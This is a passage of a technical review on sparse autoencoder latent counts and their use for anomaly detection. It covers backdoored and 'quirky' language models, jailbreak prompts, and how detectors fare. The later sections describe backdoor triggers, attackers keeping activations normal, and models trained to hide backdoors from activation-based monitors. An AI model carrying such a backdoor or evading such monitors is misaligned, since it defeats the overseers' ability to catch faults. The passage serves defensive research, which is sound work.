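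So runs can become more consistent without settling the count. If every run learns "red square" as a single latent, the runs agree, but we still don't know whether to count one concept or two. Disagreement between runs also doesn't prove that there are no true features. When Song and colleagues gave a dictionary 160 latents for 80 planted features, its latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. The dictionary had more latents than it needed, so each run learned a different set of good matches.

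The most promising reply is to count only the latents that affect what the model does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) makes functional importance the aim of training.

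Removing latents can show that some do very little, but someone still has to decide how large an effect must be for a latent to count. Removal also gives no basis for choosing between vocabularies that fit equally well. For example, removing a "red square" latent has the same effect as removing "red" and "square" together.

A sharper test removes one component and leaves the rest, as Chanin and colleagues did with "starts with S" inside the latent for "short". If the model uses a component separately, there is a good reason to count it separately, even if the dictionary doesn't give it its own latent. This argument works for individual concepts but doesn't yet give a total. Chanin and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the "starts with S" direction, so a test like theirs can confirm only the concepts someone has thought to look for.

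## Whether unusual inputs use more features or fewer

Counts from different dictionaries aren't comparable, but researchers can keep one dictionary and change the input. Two papers seem to disagree about whether a model uses more features or fewer on text unlike its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) found that unusual inputs activate more SAE latents, while *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin et al., 2026) found that harder and less familiar inputs give sparser activations.

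### More latents on text with typos

The training data of large language models cover much of the internet, so it is hard to say which inputs are out of distribution for them. Suresh and colleagues therefore began with a small GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, which they trained only on TinyStories, simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain almost no typos, so a text full of typos is clearly out of distribution for this model.

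The researchers gave a chosen share of words one typo each, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. Each token is one character and the typos don't change a text's length, so extra latents can't come from extra tokens. In layer 6 of 8, the number of active latents rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30 percent higher than on clean text.

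This number counts the different latents active anywhere in a text, so it is not the active count defined earlier. Suppose a text has three tokens and each activates two latents. If the pairs are A and B, A and B, and A and C, the text uses three different latents. If they are A and B, C and D, and E and F, it uses six. The count per token is two in both cases. The typos may therefore have made tokens share fewer latents without making any token use more.

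The dictionaries used an L1 penalty because TopK would have fixed the number of active latents in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK dictionary, so its detector can't rely on that number.

Suresh and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with typos added. Typos in 5 percent of words lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and the number of latents active in layer 19 rose as the typos increased. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, typos in 75 percent of words raised the number of active latents by about 10 percent. Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into more tokens, which may account for some of this rise.

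A test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, avoids both problems because it uses only the last token. Of 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 4,571 succeeded against Llama, and these activated more latents in layer 19 than the ones that failed. But the test included no ordinary prompts, and it gives no separate evidence that the successful jailbreaks were less familiar to the model.

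A higher count also does not necessarily mean that the model uses more concepts. The dictionary was trained on ordinary activations, and an unusual activation may overlap slightly with many of its directions. Each small overlap can switch on a latent, so the count can rise just because the dictionary describes the activation badly. Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents "spurious" and do not rely on any single latent having a clear meaning.

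### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the active latents and the reconstruction error in an *energy score*:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + z₁ log((1 − p₁)/p₁) + … + zₘ log((1 − pₘ)/pₘ)

Here zᵢ is the value of latent i, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active, and s is the median reconstruction error on the training data. Rarer latents add more to the score. A latent with a value of 1 adds 4.6 if it was active on one training example in a hundred, and 9.2 if it was active on one in ten thousand.

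The energy score uses the same logarithm as the penalty for a latent under an on-off prior, but multiplies it by the latent's value. One latent with a value of 6 therefore adds as much as six equally rare latents with values of 1, so the score can rise even when fewer latents are active.

In layer 6 of the small model, the mean score was 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half their words, and 600 for Shakespeare. It makes sense that Shakespeare is further from simple children's stories than modern poetry is. A randomly chosen text with typos in 80 percent of its words scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9 percent of the time. With typos in 20 percent of words, the rate fell to 82 percent. The mean scores don't separate the effect of the latents from that of the reconstruction error.

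### More concentrated activations on harder questions

Jin and colleagues did not use a dictionary. They examined the *last hidden state*, which is the final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, and measured how unevenly its squared length is spread over its coordinates. Their main measure, *Top-k Energy*, is the share that belongs to the largest k percent of coordinates:

Top-k Energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k percent of coordinates) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates)

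They also used *effective rank*. If coordinate i has a share pᵢ of the squared length and there are n coordinates, then

effective rank = (1/n) × exp(−p₁ log p₁ − … − pₙ log pₙ)

This is 1 if all coordinates are the same size and 1/n if only one is non-zero. In this paper, a "sparser" activation is one with a higher Top-k Energy and a lower effective rank.

Jin and colleagues made tasks harder in four ways:

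- **Harder reasoning.** For Qwen2.5-7B, three sparsity measures each had a correlation above 0.89 in size with the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.
- **More answer choices.** Raising the number of options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20 made activations sparser in nearly all of 14 subjects.
- **Conflicting knowledge.** When the prompt contradicted something the model had learned, Top-5% Energy rose by about 6 percentage points.
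- **Longer contexts.** Activations in the final layers became sparser as the background text grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the question unchanged.

The correlations above 0.89 appear to compare the averages of the five levels. With only five points, a correlation of 0.89 would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Correlations across individual problems are much weaker. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for only about 2 and 7 percent of the variation. Jin and colleagues say the effect is noisy on individual examples and clear only across a dataset.

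### A network trained from scratch

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small Transformers on invented facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and rules allowed some facts to be inferred from others. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. They tested the Transformers on facts from the training data and on new facts that followed from the rules.

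| Test facts, largest network after 2,500 steps | Accuracy | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 29.6% |
| New, from rules of three or more steps | 63% | 29.8% |
| New, from rules of one or two steps | 38% | 30.1% |

The smaller networks showed no consistent order, and even in the largest, the differences were tiny. A vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution has a Top-5% Energy of about 28 percent, so all three groups are only slightly more concentrated than noise. The short rules produced the hardest questions because they often allowed several correct answers. The last row may therefore reflect ambiguity more than unfamiliarity.

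Over a longer training run, Top-5% Energy on training examples rose from 27.5 percent to about 31.8 percent, then fell to 27.8 percent while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues suggest that the network first selects a few useful features and later spreads its information about familiar inputs over more coordinates. Unfamiliar inputs would stay sparser because this second phase is incomplete for them.

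Their theory concerns the average absolute size of the coordinates, A. *Weight decay* is a common training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. If its strength is λ and B limits all other influences on A, then, leaving out a small smoothing term,

dA/dt ≤ −λA + B

So A must fall whenever it exceeds B/λ. Later, if enough training examples remain hard and their gradients point in suitable directions, those gradients outweigh the decay and A must rise.

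The theorem does not establish the explanation. It concerns the size of the coordinates, not how concentrated they are. Halving every coordinate halves A but leaves Top-k Energy and effective rank unchanged. The theorem also describes an average over the training set, so it doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs remain sparser than familiar ones. Jin and colleagues trained their small networks without weight decay, so the first phase of the theory can't explain the curve they observed.

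### Large coordinates and active latents

The two findings may not conflict, because Top-k Energy and the active count measure different things. For example, a layer could have four coordinates and a dictionary of five latents. Four of the latents point along one coordinate each, and the fifth points equally along all four.

| Activation | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Effective rank | Active latents needed |
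|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 2, 3) | 88% | 0.40 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 25% | 1.00 | 1 |

The first activation is much sparser by Jin and colleagues' measures, but it needs four latents while the second needs only one. Rotating the second activation and the dictionary together could turn (3, 3, 3, 3) into (6, 0, 0, 0), which would raise its Top-k Energy to the maximum, but it would still need one latent. Under the linear representation hypothesis, features can point in any direction, so we shouldn't expect the number of large coordinates to match the number of features.

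Top-k Energy may also depend on a few unusual coordinates. The work on massive activations discussed under the first view found that a few enormous values dominate the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, the model Jin and colleagues used. If such values persist to the final layer, a change in Top-k Energy might mostly reflect their size.

This explanation is the most convincing, but nobody has tested it directly. Neither paper reports both Top-k Energy and the number of active latents for the same activations.

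### Middle and final layers

The two papers also looked at different layers. Suresh and colleagues reported mainly on middle and later layers, and Jin and colleagues on the final one. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the relationship that Jin and colleagues found was weakly reversed. Harder problems gave slightly less concentrated activations there, with a correlation of −0.09 between difficulty and Top-10% Energy.

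*From Noise to Narrative*, an earlier paper from Suresh's group (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), reports how many features are active in each layer of Pythia-160M when texts are cut into blocks of words and the blocks are shuffled. The table gives the mean count per token for four of the twelve layers.

| Text | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3 | 32.0 | 67.6 | 11.0 |
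| Blocks of 30 words shuffled | 12.9 | 33.0 | 71.4 | 10.4 |
| Blocks of 10 words shuffled | 12.8 | 33.4 | 80.2 | 10.4 |
| Blocks of 2 words shuffled | 12.7 | 38.5 | 130.4 | 13.5 |
| Single words shuffled | 13.1 | 43.7 | 149.0 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words more than doubled the number of active latents in layer 9 and raised it by 35 percent in the final layer, so unusual inputs don't always activate fewer latents at the end of the network. When blocks of 10 or 30 words stayed together, the count still rose in layer 9 but fell by about 6 percent in the final layer. For mild disruption, at least, whether the count rises or falls depends on the layer.

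The effect was much smaller in CLIP, an image model. Shuffling small patches of each photograph raised the mean count in layer 6 from 966 to 1,004 and changed it by less than 1 percent in every other layer. In nearly every layer, these dictionaries used more latents than the activation has dimensions (768), so they were hardly sparse.

### Hard questions and unfamiliar ones

A question's difficulty can vary separately from how unfamiliar it looks, since a competition problem can be in plain English and a very easy question can be full of typos. Perhaps unfamiliarity activates more latents and difficulty concentrates the final activation. The existing experiments don't separate the two, because adding typos to exam questions made the questions both less familiar and harder to answer.

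In one test that comes closer, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B easy questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and varied the text that came before each question.

| Text before the question | Example | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 57% |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 58% |
| False sentence | "On the inside, bananas are green." | 60% |
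| Random word | "Promotion" | 76% |

The random word had by far the largest effect, although it does not make the question much harder. This suggests that odd prompts can also concentrate the final activation, so the distinction between difficulty and unfamiliarity probably can't explain the conflict by itself. But the evidence is weak, because a single word also makes the prompt shorter than a sentence would, which could change the activation. The effective rank reported for the related sentences is also too high. It is 0.67, but under the paper's formula the average can be at most about 0.5 when 5 percent of the coordinates hold 57 percent of the squared length.

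A better experiment would add typos to both easy and hard questions, then measure active latents and Top-k Energy in every layer.

Variation between individual inputs doesn't explain the conflict either, since both findings are about averages. But it does limit what we can infer from the count for one input. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh and colleagues used the count in layer 6 to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. Their prediction ranked a mislabelled photograph above a correctly labelled one only 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

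### Long contexts

Findings on long texts conflict in a similar way. Lubana and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises with a token's position, while Jin and colleagues found that longer contexts give sparser final activations.

Both can be true, because intrinsic dimension describes how a set of activations varies, and Top-k Energy describes a single activation. Suppose each activation has ten coordinates. If the first is always 10 and the other nine vary independently between −1 and 1, about 97 percent of the squared length is in that first coordinate, but the set's intrinsic dimension is nine. If instead all ten coordinates are equal and rise and fall together, each has 10 percent of the squared length, but the set's intrinsic dimension is one.

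The studies also used different inputs. Lubana and colleagues compared positions within ordinary texts, while Jin and colleagues added background to a fixed question and measured the model just before it answered. In Jin and colleagues' tests, context length had little effect in the middle layers and a clear effect only near the final layers. A model might carry a lot of information about a long text through its middle layers, then keep mostly what it needs to predict the next token. To test this, researchers could count active latents in the middle and final layers on the same long prompts.

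### Random and foreign-language text

Other results on shuffled text also depend on what researchers measure. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated each prompt's tokens as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's dimension in each layer. They used 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. Shuffling the tokens raised the dimension, especially in the early and middle layers. They note that earlier work found the opposite when it took only the last token from each of many prompts. This resembles the main conflict, because the typo experiments counted latents over whole texts, while Jin and colleagues used only the last token.

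The result also depends on which kind of dimension is measured. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares linear dimension, which counts the straight directions needed to cover the data, with a non-linear version that allows for curved surfaces. At the end of training, the non-linear dimension differed more between layers for coherent text than for shuffled text, and the linear dimension showed the opposite pattern.

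In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh and colleagues trained dictionaries only on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of pure noise, then looked for the photographs that most activated each latent. Many latents responded to a clear category, such as elephants or cat faces, so CLIP seems to use meaningful directions even when the input is noise. But the experiment doesn't show whether noise activates more latents than a photograph does.

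*Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024) provides the closest measurement for foreign languages. It estimates a text's complexity from a language model's predictions as it reads the text. Results for books in several languages, including German and Japanese, suggested a common lower bound of about 6.5, while shuffled words averaged 13.0. This fits the finding that disorder raises complexity, but the measure does not count features. Jin and colleagues say they have not tested multilingual text, and none of these studies counted active latents in a language the model had rarely seen.

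## Whether the count can flag anomalous states

A count of active latents far outside its usual range could show that a model is in an unusual state, even if researchers can't agree on what the count means. This would work only if anomalies shift the count by more than it varies between ordinary inputs.

### Looking for a fault nobody has described

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the attempt to flag outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes someone who receives a trained model and a *trusted set* of inputs on which it behaves normally. For each new input, this person must decide whether the model is still working normally, without knowing what might be wrong with it. For example, an image model might have a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes it answer "airplane"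 whenever an image contains a checkerboard pattern. If the pattern appears on a photograph of an airplane, the answer is correct, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on faults they had planted. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The trusted set had only easy questions with names from Alice's group. The test set had hard questions with new names from both groups, and the detectors had to pick out the prompts with names from Bob's group.

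One detector used a TopK dictionary and counted the latents that were active on a test prompt but never on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues compared it with two measures that use activations directly. The first, *Mahalanobis distance*, is the distance from the average trusted activation, with more weight on directions in which trusted activations vary little. The second, the *local outlier factor*, measures how isolated an activation is compared with its neighbours. The scores below are *AUROC* values, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

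| Detector, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latents never active on trusted data | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 |

The SAE detector was nearly perfect on addition, scoring 0.998. But on sentiment and questions about city populations, the average detector for Llama performed close to chance, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

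Across tasks and layers, the SAE detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance. The two therefore tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers, though they may not have flagged the same prompts. The SAE detector also did slightly better when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.747) than when it did not (0.715), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

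### Four possible signals

The SAE detector in this test did not use the total active count, which a TopK dictionary fixes in advance. A dictionary offers several signals that can change independently. The table gives invented values for four tokens.

| Token | Active count | Latents never active on trusted data | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless, with a lot of content | 75 | 0 | 20 |
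| Backdoor trigger that has its own latent | 51 | 1 | 20 |
| Backdoor trigger that has no latent | 50 | 0 | 35 |

The total active count changes most on the harmless token and hardly at all on the two triggers. TopK fixes this count, although the number of different latents used over a whole text can still vary. BatchTopK, L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries let the count vary between inputs. AdaptiveK does too, but it sets the count from a complexity score, so the count provides no information beyond that score.

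The number of unusual latents, or how rare they are, can reveal a trigger that has its own latent. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues uses rarity this way, together with reconstruction error.

**The part left unreconstructed** can reveal the trigger that has no latent. It is available with every sparsity rule.

**The need for a new feature** is a signal that only a nonparametric model provides. Such a model would add a feature for the last token if the better fit outweighed the prior. One new feature is not suspicious, because under the two-parameter IBP with 50 features per token, ordinary text still adds one every 293 tokens after the first million. A stretch of 1,000 tokens should therefore add about 3.4, and the chance of 15 or more is about three in a million. A burst of that size would be a reasonable alarm if the prior were right, but none of the detectors described below uses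 this signal.

### False alarms over a million tokens

Suppose a detector flags every token whose active count reaches some threshold, and the mean count on normal text is 50. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as under the IBP, their variance is also 50. Real counts vary more, so the last column of the table uses a negative binomial distribution with the same mean but a variance of 250. Counts follow this distribution if each token's count is Poisson with its own mean and those means follow a gamma distribution.

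| Flag counts of at least | False alarms per million, variance 50 | False alarms per million, variance 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4,300 | 114,000 |
| 80 | 57 | 44,000 |
| 88 | 0.8 | 19,000 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 4,700 |
| 160 | Practically none | 1 |

A researcher who assumed a Poisson distribution and set the threshold at 88 would expect about one false alarm in a million tokens. With the larger variance, the same threshold would produce 19,000. If ten of the million tokens were anomalous and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 1,900 would be real. Reducing false alarms to one per million would require a threshold of 160, more than three times the mean.

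The detector would also miss most anomalies of a realistic size. Suppose an anomaly raises the expected count by 30 percent, from 50 to 65. Even with Poisson counts, only 0.4 percent of anomalous tokens would reach the threshold of 88.

Averaging the count over many tokens makes an anomaly easier to detect if it lasts. With a variance of 250, the standard deviation of a single count is 15.8, but the standard deviation of the mean of 100 independent counts is only 1.6, so a lasting rise of 15 would be very clear. The gain would be smaller in real text if the counts of neighbouring tokens rise and fall together. Averaging would also hide an anomaly confined to one token, because 15 extra latents on that token would raise the mean of 100 tokens by only 0.15.

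### Image detectors that compare patterns

Most published SAE detectors compare the pattern of active latents with a normal pattern and do not use the count. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, CVPR 2026) trained a TopK dictionary on a vision transformer's summary vector for each ImageNet photograph. The dictionary uses exactly 128 of its 7,680 latents for every photograph.

For each class, such as "bee", they averaged the latent values over the training photographs. The detector looks up the average for the class that the model predicts and keeps the 15 percent of latents with the highest averages. It rescales these averages to add up to 1, giving shares Qᵢ, and does the same for the new image's values on those latents, giving shares Pᵢ. The score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ:

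score = P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂) + …

If the class has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with the same shares scores 0, and an image with equal shares scores 0.24. Doubling all the image's values doesn't change its score, so the score depends on which latents are active and their relative strengths. Photographs of unfamiliar objects activated the usual latents of the class that the model wrongly predicted, but more weakly and evenly than real members of the class did.

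*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026) uses TopK dictionaries on several layers of an image model. For each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's latent values and the average values for the predicted class, then averages over the layers. This score also depends on which latents are active, since two images with the same number of active latents have a similarity of zero if they have none in common.

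The number of active latents, k, still matters as a setting. Detection improved as k rose and levelled off only above about 448, much higher than most values researchers choose for reading activations. The paper lists the fixed k as a limitation. It is less clear which similarity measure is best, because cosine similarity did best in this paper but worst of three measures in the CVPR paper.

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) tests the latents by adding the directions most associated with the predicted class to the image's activation and measuring how much the model's score for that class changes. This test also depends on which latents are involved.

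### Text detectors

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, wanted to detect requests outside the subject a chatbot is meant to handle. They averaged the latent values over all tokens of a text, dropped latents that are active on too many kinds of text, and kept the ten largest in each layer of Gemma 2. They then used normal texts to estimate how often each latent in one layer is followed by each latent in the next. A new text gets a high score if its transitions are rare. Because the method always keeps ten latents per layer, the count doesn't affect the score.

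They compared this with a detector that measures how much fine-tuning on normal texts changes the probability the model gives to a new text. That detector was better when the new texts came from a different source, such as film reviews instead of newsgroup posts, while the transitions were better at telling apart news topics from a single source. The transitions did poorly on customer requests in 150 narrow categories. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the dictionary's latents are too coarse, so requests from different categories activate much the same latents.

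Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, looked for unsafe behaviour using detectors trained only on safe examples, about 206,000 for each model. They used L1 dictionaries, whose counts can vary, and took the activation at the last token of the model's response. Their simpler detector has three steps:

1. Group the safe examples into clusters with similar latent values.
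2. Keep only the latents that are most often active on safe examples.
3. For a new input, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the input's latent values and the cluster's averages.

Their other detector adjusts the dictionary to each cluster and uses the size of the reconstruction error, which measures how much the dictionary leaves out. The simpler detector relies mainly on which latents are active and how strongly. It can still give a high score to an input with many extra active latents, because the differences add up, but the count is not a separate signal.

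Keeping only the common latents is the opposite of what the energy score does, since that score weights rare latents heavily. Dropping the rare latents raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 for GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 for Gemma 4 26B, but made almost no difference for two of the other models. Many rare latents may be active for reasons unrelated to safety.

The table compares the detectors with the best alternatives that do not use an SAE. A *Gaussian mixture* describes normal activations as a sum of several bell curves.

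| SAE detector and test | AUROC | Best alternative | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, five sets of unfamiliar photographs | 0.873 | Improved Mahalanobis distance | 0.887 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, vision transformer, eight image sets | 0.924 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 |
| The same, ResNet-50 | 0.896 | ViM, which combines activations and outputs | 0.893 |
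| Shaheen and Mendelson, newsgroups against film reviews, Gemma 2 2B | 0.917 | Fine-tuned model | 0.998 |
| The same, news topics | 0.920 | Fine-tuned model | 0.765 |
| The same, customer requests | 0.739 | Fine-tuned model | 0.866 |
| Chen and colleagues, mean of five models | 0.909 | Gaussian mixture | 0.903 |

Oh and colleagues emphasise the percentage of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of normal ones, so lower is better. Their figure of 41.0 percent beat the standard alternatives, but the supplement to *Sparsity as a Key* reports an average of 39.5 percent for an improved Mahalanobis distance. Several alternatives also did better on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photographs.

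A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. On Llama 3 8B, the simpler detector from Chen and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.937, but it caught only 46 percent of unsafe cases when they allowed false alarms on 5 percent of safe inputs, or 50,000 per million.

When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. At 0.265, it usually ranked harmless inputs as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores for each cluster with 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the new harmless data raised the range to 0.962–0.986. But this adjustment requires labelled examples of the fault, which mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without.

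### Anomalies without a latent

A dictionary learns its latents from data, so it may have no latent for an anomaly that never occurs in that data. The anomaly then may not change how many latents are active or which ones. A dictionary can also miss features that do occur in its training data. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features.

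One reply is to train the dictionary on everything the model has processed, including inputs nobody has checked, and use the trusted set only to learn which latents are normal. An anomaly in the unchecked data could then get its own latent. In the quirky-model test, access to unlabelled test data helped detectors that used activations directly, and the best average AUROC for Mistral rose from 0.852 to 0.936. But the dictionary can learn an anomaly only if it has already occurred often enough, so we can't rely on this method to catch a rare and dangerous fault the first time.

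Another reply is that the reconstruction error should rise when the dictionary lacks a latent for the anomaly. If the anomaly adds a direction of strength 3 at right angles to all the dictionary's directions, the squared error rises by 9. Whether that rise is noticeable depends on how much the error normally varies. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses activations into a few numbers without any sparsity, might also detect the anomaly this way, so this reply gives little reason to use a *sparse* dictionary.

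A better reason is that an anomaly may combine familiar latents in an unfamiliar way. A backdoor could activate latents for "airplane" and "checkerboard", which are each common but rarely active together. Shaheen and Mendelson use a version of this idea when they score transitions between layers. Such a backdoor requires no new latent, and the total count would not reveal it.

### Activation length and text length

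The count can change for reasons unrelated to the number of concepts. Suppose a JumpReLU dictionary has no bias terms and a threshold of 0.8 for every latent. If three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, only the first is active. Doubling the activation's length without changing its direction raises the scores to 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0, so all three become active. A detector based on the count may therefore mostly measure the activation's length.

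Rescaling all activations to the same length before encoding them would remove this effect. The two image detectors that compare patterns are already unaffected by the overall scale of the latent values. Chen and colleagues' simpler detector is affected by it, so some of its success could come from activation length. Length may itself be a useful sign of an anomaly, but if so, it would be simpler to measure it directly.

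Longer texts also activate more distinct latents in total and give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each normal token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent for a text of 100 tokens and 63 percent for a text of 1,000. Using the mean count per token removes part of the problem, but the count may also depend on a token's position. A fair test would compare tokens at similar positions and check whether the count improves a detector that already uses activation length. None of these studies reports such a test.

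### Simple probes and distances

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. One used probes on SAE latents, and the other, which is much simpler, used linear probes trained on the model's activations. The final test used new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

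The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected probes with few latents to generalize better, because they should be less able to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

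Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions. These probes scored less than 0.002 below probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 below them for unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. They suggest missing directions as one possible reason for the poor results, and their team later gave SAE research a lower priority.

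Other comparisons point the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where SAE probes should have an advantage, including finding accidental patterns in data, and matched the results with simple methods. In a post about this research, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

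These results matter less for unknown faults, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of the fault and so can't replace a detector that has seen only normal data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues had some success with this, using an SAE to find that only the harmless prompts in an early data set contained questions. A probe could have learned this accidental difference instead of harmful intent.

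Distance measures and Gaussian mixtures are closer competitors, because they also need only normal data. They did about as well as SAE detectors in most of the tests above. The clearest exception is the July 2026 method on a vision transformer, and part of its advantage came from using several layers. A nearest-neighbour detector improved even more when it used those layers, though it still scored lower. An SAE may be worth using even at equal accuracy if its latents help a person understand an alarm. In the July 2026 study, a vision-language model rated active latents as matching the content of normal images more often than that of unfamiliar ones.

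More generally, an attacker may design inputs that keep a model's activations looking normal. The count should be especially easy to imitate, because very different activations can have the same count. Keenan and colleagues therefore avoid using activations. They make many small changes to the model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error, on the new input and on the trusted inputs. For the new input, they treat the model's own answer as correct. The losses should rise and fall together if the model processes both in the same way, but be less closely related if a backdoor produced the answer. This method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several types of language-model backdoor, even in models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations.
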